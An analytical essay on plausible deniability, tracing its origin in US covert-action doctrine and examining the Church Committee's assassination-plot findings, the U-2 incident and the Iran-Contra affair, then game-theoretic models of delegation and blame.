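# Plausible deniability and agents that escalate without orders

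## What plausible deniability is and where it came from

Plausible deniability is the ability of a leader, firm or government to believably deny responsibility for an act, because the evidence does not show that they ordered it or knew of it. A leader who expects punishment for ordering a hostile act therefore has a reason to prefer subordinates who will do it without an order. The leader gets the result, and if the act comes to light, investigators have no order to find. American officials wrote deniability into the rules for secret operations in 1948, and much of the modern vocabulary comes from them, but the practice is far older. Neil Mitchell, in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck* (2021), recalls that in 1502 Cesare Borgia let a Spanish minister take the blame for cruel methods and then had him executed, apparently with the public's approval.

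The *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf the *agent* acts. The agent may be an employee, an intelligence officer, an AI system, or a *proxy*, meaning an armed group, hacker group or other outside party that a state sponsors against its rivals. Economists use the same terms, but as Mitchell points out, they mostly worry about agents who cheat their principals. When blame is at stake, principals can also cheat their agents.

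*Escalation* is a step that makes a conflict more intense or carries it across a threshold the parties consider important. It is *unbidden* when the agent takes that step without the principal's order or request. *Attribution* is the factual or legal judgment that an act belongs to a particular principal, and *disavowal* is the principal's later statement that the agent acted without authority. A disavowal has to work on an *audience*, meaning anyone who can punish the principal, such as voters, courts, a legislature, the target or other states. The act itself need not stay secret. Everyone may know that a factory burned down, as long as the principal keeps them from proving who was behind the fire.

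### Orders, hints, inferences and forbidden acts

Quite different dealings between a principal and an agent can end in the same act. The plainest is an explicit order. In the fall of 1960, superiors at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked two officials to assassinate the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba, and the agency sent poison to the Congo for the purpose. The case is one of five in the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the interim report of a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies under Senator Frank Church. (Nobody ever gave Lumumba the poison. Congolese rivals killed him early in 1961, and the committee found no evidence of an American part in his death.)

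A leader can hint at what they want without ordering it. According to tradition, Henry II of England, who was in a dispute with Archbishop Thomas Becket, asked aloud who would rid him of this troublesome priest. Four of his knights then killed Becket in 1170.

With an inference, the agent concludes from the principal's aims, and from how badly the principal seems to want them, that the act would be welcome, though the principal did not mean to convey any wish for it. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations during part of its long effort to kill Fidel Castro, testified that nobody had expressly authorized him to do it. His superiors had asked the agency to get rid of Castro and had put no limits on the means, so he took killing to be permitted. The difference between a hint and an inference is what the speaker intended, so whether Henry's knights acted on a hint or an inference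 depends on whether he wanted them to act or had merely lost his temper.

Last, an agent may do what the principal would have forbidden, or did forbid. The United States had given guns to dissidents in the Dominican Republic who meant to kill the dictator Rafael Trujillo. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, CIA headquarters told its officers in the Dominican Republic to have the dissidents "turn off" the attempt. According to the Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions*, the dissidents replied that the assassination was their own affair and that they would not call it off for Washington's convenience. They shot Trujillo at the end of May.

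Outsiders usually see only the act and the disavowal that follows. A principal who says "I gave no such order" may be telling the truth, because the agent acted on a hint, acted on an inference or did something forbidden, or may be lying about an order that was kept out of writing. Even the Trujillo case is less clear than it looks. The day before the killing, President Kennedy cabled the American representative that the United States could not condone assassination as a general policy, but in the same cable he promised to recognize a provisional government if the plotters set one up. The committee thought he might have been objecting sincerely, protecting the United States against the charge of complicity, or both.

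Asking the people involved does not settle much either, since an agent in trouble gains by claiming to have had authority and a principal in trouble gains by denying having given it. When investigators exposed the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers had done it on their own. According to Mitchell, the *New York Times* later reported that those engineers had sought top management's approval from the start.

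In 1970 President Nixon instructed the CIA to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, and the agency encouraged officers who were planning a coup. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger later testified that the White House had called off the coup effort on October 15, but CIA officials testified that they continued with White House knowledge. The CIA's memorandum of the October 15 meeting records Kissinger telling the agency to keep up the pressure on "every Allende weak spot in sight". Kissinger accepted the memorandum as substantially correct but remembered the message as an instruction to stand down, and he said its CIA writers had every incentive to record as much authority for themselves as they could. A week after the meeting, kidnappers fatally wounded General René Schneider, the commander of the Chilean army. The Church Committee examined calendars, cables and testimony but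 could not determine how much the White House knew about the CIA's activities after October 15.

### A rule about foreign governments

The American doctrine began as a way to hide the country's role in covert operations from other countries. In December 1947 the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defense officials, directed the CIA to conduct covert psychological operations against Soviet influence. Three months earlier, the agency's general counsel had concluded that Congress had not intended the CIA to conduct such operations. The State Department soon grew unhappy with the results, and officials quarreled through the spring over who should control the work. The council then approved a broader directive, NSC 10/2, on June 17, 1948, according to *Psychological and Political Warfare*, the U.S. Department of State's collection of the surviving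 documents.

NSC 10/2 expanded the CIA's role from psychological operations to covert operations in general. The council defined these partly as operations planned so that outsiders could not see that the US government was responsible. If outsiders uncovered one anyway, the government should be able to "plausibly disclaim" responsibility.

That definition contains nothing about hiding operations from the president, and the officials who argued over the drafts wanted more supervision at home. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, wrote that if the government was to run such operations at all, it must do so under his department's "intimate direction and control". The final text did not give the department that control. According to historians at the U.S. Department of State, it required the director of central intelligence to ensure, through representatives of the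 State and Defense departments, that operations fitted American policy, and disagreements went to the full council. Officials at home were thus meant to know about operations that the government would deny abroad. The historians also caution about how far to trust the written record, because many early documents no longer exist and officials may have deliberately written down as little as possible.

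NSC 5412/2, issued in December 1955, kept the earlier directive's requirement that the United States be able to plausibly deny sponsoring covert operations (National Security Council, 1955). From that year, a subcommittee called the Special Group approved these operations. Its members were the president's national security assistant, the director of central intelligence and senior officials from State and Defense, and its chairman usually decided which projects the president needed to consider. Because the group could approve an operation without the president, it also gave him a way to avoid approving it himself. The Church Committee called the Special Group and its successor "circuit breakers" for presidents.

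### How officials turned the rule inward

By the 1960s, "plausible deniability" covered two different denials. A state could deny its role in an operation, which protected it from foreigners, or a leader could concede the state's role but deny having known about it, which protected the leader from the country's own public, legislature and courts. In *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, the chapter of its 1975 report that deals with the doctrine, the Church Committee concluded that officials had extended the first denial to include the second, "to mask decisions of the President and his senior staff members".

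They described several habits that stretched plausible deniability. Subordinates told their superiors only part of what an operation involved, so that the superiors could deny it. When they had to discuss it, they used euphemisms. Richard Bissell, who preceded Helms as head of clandestine operations, testified that he and a colleague had briefed Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, "circumlocutiously" on the use of gangsters against Castro, though he was certain Dulles had understood. Officials treated approval of a broad aim, such as keeping Allende out of office, as approval of any step that seemed to serve it. They also assumed that permission from one director still held under the next.

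The same habits could work from the top down. The committee noted that a president might use roundabout language to convey a wish for a sensitive operation, or might not understand when someone was informing him in such language. It also warned that policymakers could deliberately give loose, general instructions to escape responsibility for embarrassing acts. This is the simplest form of the incentive to escalate without orders, though the senators described it as a danger and did not claim to have found a president doing it.

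They thought the arrangement was absurd because a superior has to know little enough to deny the operation honestly but enough to consent to it, and double talk cannot reliably achieve both. They also acknowledged that deniability might not explain all the euphemism, since some of the people involved perhaps could not bring themselves to say "kill".

During the hearings, Senator Charles Mathias raised the Becket story with Helms and asked whether a director of central intelligence might take words like Henry's as presidential authorization. Helms agreed that a director might. He said that anyone in his position would have found it very difficult to discuss assassination with a president, and that he and his colleagues felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

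### What the committee could establish about Castro

CIA officers plotted against Castro's life from 1960 to 1965. They considered poison cigars and a contaminated diving suit, recruited underworld figures, and apparently got poison pills as far as Cuba. The Church Committee could trace clear authorization up to the agency's deputy director for plans, a post held by Bissell and then Helms. Above that level, its findings were less certain. Dulles, then the agency's director, had approved "thorough consideration" of Castro's "elimination" in December 1959, and the committee thought it likely that he knew of and authorized the actual plots. It found no evidence that his successor, John McCone, knew of the plots that continued while he was director.

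The committee found too little evidence to conclude that Eisenhower, Kennedy or Johnson had authorized the killing of Castro. The only suggestion that any of them had came from Bissell, who believed that Dulles would have told Eisenhower and Kennedy in veiled terms. The senators did not adopt this view, which required that Dulles knew of the plot, that he went privately to the presidents (something Helms testified that plausible denial forbade), and that they understood his hints. The presidents' surviving advisers all contradicted Bissell's view in their testimony. The committee thought the record on Lumumba was strong enough for a "reasonable inference" that Eisenhower had authorized that plot, but it did not make a finding there either.

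It could document how differently people had understood the same words. McCone wrote in 1967 that phrases like "dispose of Castro" and "knock off Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government, though he wrote this after a newspaper column had alleged a CIA plot, so he had a reason to remember it that way. Helms had taken such phrases as authority to kill. But Bissell testified that he had believed an assassination would need formal and explicit approval, and Helms's own assistant, George McManus, said it had never occurred to him to read the attorney general's vigorous language as permission. Helms himself did not infer any authority to assassinate in 1970, under pressure over Chile that he described as no weaker, because he had already decided that the agency would not assassinate anyone while he was director.

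So the result depended a good deal on who was listening. If that is right, a principal who wants a killing without ordering it only has to press hard for the goal and leave the matter with a subordinate of the right temperament; the wording need not be especially well chosen. Nobody showed that Kennedy or Eisenhower did this deliberately, and an honest principal in a hurry could cause the same outcome by accident.

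Silence after the fact had a similar effect. In May 1962, CIA officials told Attorney General Robert Kennedy about an earlier plot against Castro and left him believing it was over, though it was still going on. By their account, he was displeased that nobody had consulted him. The committee found no evidence that he told them never to try it again, and no written order against assassination existed until Helms issued one within the agency in 1972.

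The senators could not choose between two explanations, because both would have left the same files behind. The presidents may have authorized the plots, with the system of denial hiding their approval. Or authority may have been so loosely held that a government agency tried for years to kill a foreign leader without the president's approval. The committee held each president ultimately responsible either way, since a president should have known. Congress later passed laws on who must approve covert action, and the question of what a president had known about his staff's actions arose again in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

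### Eisenhower and the U-2

Leaders do not always use deniability when it is available. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces brought down a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, deep inside the Soviet Union. The US government falsely claimed that a NASA aircraft had gone missing after straying near Turkey. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then announced that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody.

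At that point Eisenhower could still have blamed his subordinates, and for about a day his government did. Khrushchev had publicly seemed to clear him of personal blame. According to Time's *High Cards*, the administration went along with this and admitted the flight, but said the authorities in Washington had not known of it. Dulles offered to resign and take responsibility. Douglas Dillon, acting secretary of state when the plane went down, recalled in an interview in ADST's *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, that this was "usually the way spy things were done". The State Department also advised it, with a summit in Paris only days away.

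James Hagerty, the White House press secretary, talked President Eisenhower out of letting Dulles take all the blame. He argued that it would look as though Eisenhower did not know what was going on in his own government. Critics were already making that charge, and the statement that Washington had been unaware of the flight had set off a similar outcry. Disavowing an agent means admitting ignorance or a loss of control, and Eisenhower accepted responsibility because he judged that admission worse than the blame.

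The choice did diplomatic damage. Khrushchev broke off the summit and withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union, as the CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) records. Dillon believed that the Soviets would have gone ahead if the president had said that he was sorry and had not known. He was guessing more than 25 years later, and when pressed he said he could not tell how much difference it would have made. But his guess fits Khrushchev's public remarks at the time, and it suggests that a plea of ignorance might have satisfied Moscow, though it would have hurt Eisenhower at home. Pakistan, whose president had secretly let the plane take off from his territory, had also counted on the cover story. The American ambassador there recalled that the admission surprised him and made his dealings with the Soviets harder.

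In his public statement of May 11, which Alpha History reproduces, Eisenhower said that intelligence organizations worked under "broad directives", whereas the armed forces had to stay under strict control in every detail. He was more direct in private, telling congressional leaders on May 26 that the president alone has to decide on espionage of this kind and has to accept responsibility for it.

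He kept some deniability, though. Minutes published by the U.S. Department of State show that two days before that breakfast, he told the National Security Council how officials should testify to Congress. Officials were to make clear that the basic decision to fly over Soviet territory was his, without giving the impression that he had approved specific flights or their timing. By Dillon's account, he had approved this flight and set the last day on which it could go, which was the day it flew.

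## How staff acted and the president denied in the Iran-Contra affair

Eisenhower took responsibility for the U-2 program and kept some distance from its details. A quarter of a century later, a subordinate of President Ronald Reagan created similar distance without asking him. Reagan's staff sold American missiles to Iran, which he had authorized, and spent part of the profit on a rebel army in Nicaragua, which he said he had known nothing about. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, testified that he had approved the spending on the rebels himself and deliberately kept it from the president.

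### The Contras and the Boland Amendment

The Contras were armed opponents of the Sandinistas, the socialist party that governed Nicaragua. By the end of 1981 the CIA was supporting them. According to *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), Congress first prohibited aid meant to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, then limited all aid to $24 million for fiscal year 1984. In the spring of 1984 lawmakers learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors, and that October they cut off all money for the Contras' military operations.

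These restrictions are called the Boland Amendment, after Representative Edward Boland. Reagan signed the strictest version into law in October 1984. It took up a few paragraphs of a spending bill of about 1,200 pages, and a veto would have brought the government to a standstill just before an election. In *Minority Report*, eight Republicans who dissented from the committees' report, including Cheney and Broomfield, said he should have vetoed it anyway and argued the issue in public.

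Reagan told Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser until December 1985, to keep the Contras together "body and soul". Reagan said he also told his staff to stay within the law. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who later investigated the affair, called these "two virtually incompatible objectives" in *President Reagan*, a chapter of his final report.

The staff had an argument that they could meet both. The amendment restricted intelligence agencies, and the president's Intelligence Oversight Board decided that the National Security Council was not one, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair*. McFarlane thought the ban covered the council's staff, but Poindexter disagreed. Neither man sought a legal opinion, as the committees noted in a passage reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

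Most of the money came from foreign governments. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, part of which King Fahd promised Reagan in person, and Taiwan gave $2 million. At a June 1984 meeting where his advisers discussed whether to ask other countries for money, Reagan warned that if the story got out "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House". McFarlane took the remark as an order not to tell Congress, but not to lie if asked.

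Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the council's staff, ran the work day to day and took control of the donations in July 1985. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his associate Albert Hakim set up a private organization they called the Enterprise to spend the money. It had its own planes, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts, and it supplied the Contras largely at North's direction. Officials across the government helped when North asked. Walsh thought they would have done so only if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the president had tacitly authorized North. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for the region, later said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions".

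Reagan knew about the Saudi money and that North handled Contra matters, and he received regular briefings on how the Contras were doing. He denied knowing that North was planning or supplying their military operations. Poindexter recalled telling Reagan about Secord's private supply effort and about an airstrip in Costa Rica.

In a surviving document from October 1985, North asked for presidential approval of reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua. He explained in an attached note that the Contras would get the resulting intelligence, along with two recoilless rifles for sinking one or two ships that carried arms. The request is marked "President Approved", which Poindexter said meant that he had briefed Reagan aloud. Poindexter could not remember whether he had mentioned the note. So Reagan apparently approved the flights, but nobody can say whether he knew about the planned attack.

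### The sale Reagan authorized

In 1985, Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed extremist group in Lebanon, was holding seven Americans hostage. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran, and its public policy was to make no concessions to hostage-takers. That summer Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in return for the hostages, and Reagan agreed. Israel shipped 504 TOW antitank missiles in August and September, and Hezbollah released one hostage. In November Israel sent 18 HAWK antiaircraft missiles with the CIA's help, but Hezbollah released no more hostages in return.

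The CIA's help created a legal problem because the law allowed the agency to take part in such an operation only if the president first made a *finding*, a determination that the operation was important to national security. A signed finding records the president's approval, which makes it hard for him to plead ignorance at home. According to Poindexter, Reagan signed one on December 5, 1985, to cover the November shipment after the fact. It described a plain trade of arms for hostages.

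Two days later the secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, objected to any more sales, and Weinberger argued that they would be illegal. Reagan replied that he could explain breaking the statute to the American people but could not explain letting the hostages die. On January 17, 1986, he signed another finding, under which the United States would sell missiles directly to Iran, and directed that Congress not be told. The finding did not mention Nicaragua and listed three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence, and the release of the hostages.

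### The profit he said he did not know about

The Enterprise acted as middleman for the 1986 sales. Iran paid it in advance for each shipment, and it then paid the CIA, which paid the Defense Department. The Enterprise charged Iran much more than it passed on, leaving roughly $16 million over the year after delivery costs. North had about $4 million of this spent on the Contras, which became known as the diversion. Secord and Hakim took $4.4 million of the rest in commissions, spent another $2.2 million on themselves and set aside more than $4 million in Swiss accounts.

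North had already done something similar on a smaller scale. In November 1985 Israel advanced the Enterprise $1 million to transport 120 HAWK missiles. Only 18 were shipped, and North told the Enterprise to keep the remaining $800,000 and spend it on the Contras. Early in February 1986 he proposed the larger scheme to Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane two months before. Poindexter approved it at once as "bridge financing" until Congress resumed its aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*.

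The diversion supplied only about a tenth of the roughly $40 million raised for the Contras during the cutoff, but it was a serious political danger because it joined the two operations Congress was most likely to object to. It also raised the question of whether the staff had spent government money, since the missiles had belonged to the United States.

### November 1986

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's supply planes and captured Eugene Hasenfus, an American crew member. Poindexter assured Reagan that the flight had nothing to do with the government, and Reagan repeated this to a reporter. Walsh could not prove that Reagan knew this was false. If he did not, the ignorance that was supposed to protect him had led him to vouch publicly for a statement that others could disprove.

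A Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales on November 3. For the next three weeks, Reagan's advisers gave Congress and the public a false account of the 1985 shipments, which several of them thought might have been illegal. At a meeting on November 24, Attorney General Edwin Meese said the president had not known about the HAWK shipment. Poindexter added that McFarlane had handled the 1985 sales alone. Most people in the room knew this was wrong. Two days earlier, Shultz had told Meese that Reagan remembered knowing about the shipment.

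Meanwhile, Meese's aides had found a memorandum in North's files that described the diversion. Meese told Reagan about it, and both Meese and Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, said the president looked shocked. On November 25 Reagan announced that Poindexter had resigned and that North was dismissed. Meese then told reporters that Reagan had not known about the diversion or the Israeli shipments of 1985. Reagan had in fact known about the shipments, but no one has ever disproved the denial about the diversion. Reporters heard both denials from Meese that afternoon and had no way to tell which to believe.

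In a New York Times/CBS News poll taken a few days later, 46 percent of respondents approved of how Reagan was doing his job, down from 67 percent a month before. The poll does not show how much of the drop came from anger at the diversion and how much from anger at the arms sales. But not knowing about the diversion was no defense for selling missiles to Iran, which Reagan had done against his own stated policy.

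By then the two aides had destroyed much of the evidence. North shredded documents, including most of his memoranda on the diversion. In one week he deleted 736 messages from the office computer system and Poindexter deleted 5,012, though backup tapes preserved copies of most of them. Poindexter also tore up the finding of December 1985, which recorded the president's approval, because he thought it would embarrass him. He had made sure that no such approval existed for the diversion. The shredding may also have hurt Reagan, because the lost papers might have confirmed that he knew nothing of the diversion.

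### Why Poindexter did not ask

Poindexter testified before the congressional committees in July 1987, under a grant of immunity that kept prosecutors from using what he said against him. In the transcript published by Brown University, he says that "the buck stops here with me" and gives two reasons for not asking Reagan about the diversion. He was sure that Reagan would approve, because the diversion carried out an existing policy of supporting the Contras, so he felt he had the authority to decide. He also knew that it would be very controversial if it leaked, so he deliberately did not ask, in order to "insulate him from the decision and provide some future deniability".

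These reasons conflict. Reagan hardly needed protecting from the diversion if it was routine enough for an adviser to approve alone. If it could wreck his presidency, he had every reason to want to make the choice himself. Arthur Liman, the Senate committee's chief counsel, asked Poindexter whether the president should have had that choice. Poindexter answered that the thought had not crossed his mind at the time. Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit* reported one committee staffer's complaint that Poindexter had apparently thought his decisions "either too controversial or too unimportant to belabor the President with".

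Still, Poindexter's position makes sense for an aide who treats his superior's goal as settled and sees his own job as reaching it with the least harm to that superior. He agreed with Liman that he had seen protecting the president from political damage as part of his job. The Church Committee had described much the same habit in the CIA a decade earlier.

Poindexter said he would very likely have told Reagan about the diversion if Reagan had asked. He was tempted to mention it on the flight home from a summit in Tokyo in 1986, and he believed Reagan "would have enjoyed knowing about it". Reagan had never heard of the diversion, so he could not have asked about it directly, but he could have asked who was paying for the Contras once the Saudi money ran out. Poindexter could not recall him asking about their fundraising during the two years of the ban.

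North gave a different account in another transcript published by Brown University, saying that he never discussed the diversion with Reagan but assumed throughout that the president had approved it. He had written perhaps five memoranda seeking that approval. Poindexter said he could not remember receiving any of them. At Poindexter's later trial, North testified that projects paid for in this way "ought to have the authority of the President behind them".

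On this evidence, North was not trying to act without orders. He asked for permission and assumed he had it, and the one man who knew that nobody had asked the president did not correct him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Document Tells of Bush Contra Role*, North later told the jury at his trial that his superiors had authorized all his Contra work. "I was not stepping in," he said. "I was brought in." His word should be treated with some caution, though. Secord testified that North had claimed to have discussed the diversion with Reagan, and North admitted inventing the conversation to raise Secord's morale.

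### What Reagan would have said

The White House rejected Poindexter's guess about the president. Howard Baker, by then chief of staff, quoted Reagan as saying that if he had known about the diversion, "I would have stopped it". Poindexter held to his view and said people could draw their own conclusions.

Both men had something to gain from their answers. Poindexter needed Reagan's probable approval to justify having acted alone, and Reagan needed to have opposed the scheme to distance himself from it. In Poindexter's favor, Reagan had welcomed foreign money for the Contras and had shown with the Iran sales that a statute would not necessarily stop him. In Reagan's favor, the attorney general at the time had advised in 1984 that other countries could give the Contras their own money, but that advice did not cover the profits from selling American weapons.

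The staff had misjudged Reagan's wishes on other matters too. In the autumn of 1986 Hakim negotiated a nine-point agreement with Iranian representatives, in which he and Secord promised a plan to free 17 prisoners in Kuwait, held for attacks including one on the US embassy there. Poindexter testified that Reagan had approved the agreement. But when Shultz told Reagan in December what it contained, the president reacted, in Shultz's words, "like he had been kicked in the belly". North and Secord had also told the Iranians that Reagan agreed that Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, had to go. They had not cleared this with Reagan, and it contradicted American policy. The aides' confidence that they knew what the president wanted is therefore weak evidence that they did.

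Poindexter's account changed when he faced prison. A grand jury indicted him in 1988, and in 1990 he stood trial for conspiracy, obstructing Congress and making false statements to it. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, his lawyers tried to persuade the jury that the president had approved his actions. Poindexter did not testify, and called Reagan as a witness instead.

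Reagan gave seven hours of videotaped testimony and was friendly to Poindexter, his former adviser. He called the Iran operation "a covert action that was taken at my behest". When he was shown the misleading letters in which Poindexter had assured Congress that the staff was obeying the law, he said he agreed with them completely and might have added some profanity. But he said he would not have approved giving Congress false information or carrying out a diversion. Asked whether Poindexter should have told him about the diversion, he answered: "Yes. Unless maybe he thought he was protecting me from something." The jury convicted Poindexter on all five counts.

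Poindexter's defense at trial did not directly contradict his testimony to Congress. The trial was about concealment, and Reagan could have known about the Contra operation and the denials without knowing about the diversion. But Poindexter shifted responsibility to Reagan once a jury could convict him, after accepting it himself when he testified with immunity.

### Whom the investigators blamed

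Reagan himself appointed the first inquiry, a three-member commission under former Senator John Tower, which reported in February 1987. He told the commission in January that he had approved Israel's first shipment in advance, and in February that he had not. He then wrote that he had let other people's recollections influence him and that he did not remember. The commission thought he had most likely approved the shipment in advance. It knew of no evidence that he had been aware of the diversion, and it criticized him for managing his staff too loosely.

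The majority members of the congressional committees issued their report that November. They did not decide whether Reagan had known about the diversion, partly because so many documents were gone, but they still held him responsible. If he did not know what his advisers were doing, they wrote, "he should have". They concluded that he had created or at least tolerated an environment in which his staff were certain they were carrying out his policy, and that a "cabal of the zealots" had taken charge.

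The majority still accepted plausible denial toward foreign targets, much as the National Security Council had defined it in 1948. But it held that officials must never design an operation to be hidden from the country's highest elected officials.

Cheney and his colleagues saw "mistakes in judgment and nothing more". They thought most of what the staff had done was legal, and that the secrecy came from a justified fear of leaks and a long quarrel with Congress over Nicaragua. They also thought the majority had treated Reagan unfairly over the diversion. His diaries and the testimony of North, Meese, Regan and the council's lawyer all supported Poindexter's statement that the president did not know, and they considered this among the best-supported conclusions in the inquiry. They accepted that Reagan should have known, but did not think anyone could fault him for missing a decision his adviser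 had hidden from him.

They did not defend Poindexter either. They found nothing to justify the diversion, and their argument against his kind of loyalty did not depend on sympathy for Congress. They reasoned that the Constitution gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs on the understanding that presidents will answer for how they use it. An adviser who uses that discretion without telling the president undermines the reason for granting it.

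Parts of the minority's reading have held up better than others. Walsh kept investigating for years, obtained notes that the committees had never seen, and still found no direct evidence that Reagan had known about the diversion. But the minority also wrote that there was no administration-wide dishonesty or cover-up, and the notes he obtained in 1991 and 1992 showed senior officials sitting silently through a false account of the 1985 sales.

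Walsh also disagreed with the majority, and he rejected the idea of a cabal in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*. He wrote that North, Poindexter and the others had kept their superiors informed of their activities in general terms, and that those superiors "either condoned or turned a blind eye to them". In the office's *Executive Summary*, he also concluded that the president's senior advisers took part in a strategy to make scapegoats of McFarlane, Poindexter and North.

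North had similarly told Congress that William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had proposed making North the "fall guy" if the operation became public, with Poindexter joining him if necessary. Poindexter said he had never heard of such a plan. The evidence for it is weak, because Casey had died in May 1987 and North gained by sharing the blame with him. Walsh's conclusion about the advisers has better support, because he could compare what they said in November 1986 with notes that several of them took at the time.

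Walsh also doubted that Reagan was as ignorant as he claimed. The Iranians repeatedly broke their promises in 1986, and Walsh thought Reagan was unlikely to have tolerated this unless he knew that the arms sales were paying for the Contras. Walsh was guessing at Reagan's motive. Reagan's diary suggests that he tolerated the broken promises because he wanted to get the hostages out, a goal he mentioned repeatedly in the entries on Iran that Walsh quoted.

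### Convictions, reversals and pardons

Walsh charged 14 people, and 11 pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, as the Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* records. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989, and the judge gave him a suspended sentence and a fine. Poindexter was sentenced to six months in prison. Appeals courts set aside both convictions because trial witnesses might have been influenced by what the two men had told Congress under immunity. Walsh had warned the committees that this could happen. According to Walsh, Reagan was the first to ask for immunity for both men, so that they could clear him.

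On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned six defendants, including McFarlane, Abrams, and Weinberger. Weinberger's trial for perjury and false statements was less than two weeks away. Walsh told Congress that the pardons were a "grave disservice to the citizens of this country", according to the National Security Archive. Thomas Clines, an associate of the Enterprise, was the only defendant who went to prison, for tax offenses.

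Walsh concluded that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Reagan had known about his subordinates' crimes. That was enough to protect Reagan in a criminal case, but voters and legislators do not need such proof. The majority in Congress blamed him whether or not he had known, and public approval of him had fallen long before anyone established what he knew.

The denial probably also helped him somewhat politically. Meese testified that he had feared the diversion could lead to impeachment, and that he believed he had discussed the danger with Reagan. After Poindexter's first day of testimony in July 1987, Representative Henry Hyde, a loyal supporter of the president, said "the mega-question has been answered". Nobody knows how Congress would have responded to proof that Reagan had approved the diversion, but its response could well have hurt him more than a lower approval rating.

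### Whether Reagan wanted not to know

Poindexter testified that the deniability was his own idea. Investigators found no instruction from Reagan to keep such decisions from him, and no sign that Reagan had chosen Poindexter because Poindexter would do so. An agent who thinks loyalty requires this kind of cover can evidently provide it without being asked. It is much harder to tell whether the principal is glad to have it.

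The nearest thing to direct evidence of what Reagan wanted is a telephone call. On the evening of November 25, 1986, after dismissing North, Reagan spoke to him by phone for two minutes. North's assistant, Robert Earl, testified that North told him afterward that the president had said it was important that he not know. North said that Earl was mistaken and that Reagan's words had been "I just didn't know". Earl's account is secondhand, and even if he remembered it correctly, Reagan was speaking after the story had broken, so his words would not show what he had wanted in February, when Poindexter made his decision.

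Other signs are indirect. Reagan set a goal that the law obstructed, rarely asked how his staff were reaching it, and relied on their assurances that they were obeying the law. The majority noted that a year after the exposure, he had still not condemned what they did. An ambitious aide might well have concluded that he preferred not to hear the details. But Reagan was also known for leaving details to others when he had nothing to hide, so inattention explains these habits about as well as deliberate avoidance does.

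Reagan's conduct over Iran counts against the view that he deliberately avoided knowing about the diversion. The arms sales were at least as embarrassing, yet he approved them himself, over the objections of two senior cabinet members, and signed his name to them. Poindexter described him to the committees as a president "very willing to take unpopular positions". Reagan did want secrecy, and he noted in his diary in December 1985 that he "won't even write in this diary what we're up to". But he knew about the sales and was keeping them secret from Congress and the public.

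## When a principal gains from an agent who needs no order

Nobody could establish whether Reagan preferred not to know about the diversion, but it is easier to say when a leader in his position would have a reason to. Mitchell suspects that economists have explored blame less than any other reason to delegate, but a few economists and political scientists have modeled it formally. Each player in such a model has stated aims and limited information, and picks the move that best serves those aims, given what the player expects of the others. An *equilibrium* is a set of moves and beliefs that no player has a reason to depart from alone. These models cannot show what any real president wanted, but they help work out what an audience would have to believe for a leader to benefit from not knowing.

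### Voters who cannot see who decided

Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, modeled a legislator who can set a policy himself or leave the choice to an expert bureaucrat. He cares about both the resulting policy and how his choice affects his chances at the next election. Voters learn less about him from the policy if he delegates than if he sets it himself, because somebody else chose it and because wanting an expert's judgment is a respectable reason to delegate. Fox and Jordan identified conditions under which delegation gives the politician some plausible deniability. In some circumstances, voters are then better off if he has less freedom to delegate.

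The bureaucrat in that model decides only what the legislator hands over. In Strayhorn's *Plausible deniability* (2019), politicians can pursue corruption directly or through an agent, but occasionally a "rogue agent" pursues it without any encouragement. Voters who learn of corruption have to weigh these explanations, and sometimes the politician can plausibly deny any part in it. Strayhorn found an equilibrium in which voters rationally reelect the politician after such a case. Politicians are more likely to delegate corruption when they expect this leniency.

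Rogue agents are therefore useful even to politicians who never employ one. Once a few agents act alone, any politician whose agent commits a crime can claim that the agent acted without orders. If agents never acted alone, voters could trace every agent's crime back to the politician, and working through an agent would hide nothing.

The lenience of Strayhorn's voters has a *non-monotonic* relation to transparency, to the politician's competence and to the agent's own taste for corruption. An increase in any of these can make voters more lenient over one range and less lenient over another. The agent's taste for corruption may have this effect because a greedier agent is more likely to have acted alone, which helps to clear the politician, but is also a more willing accomplice.

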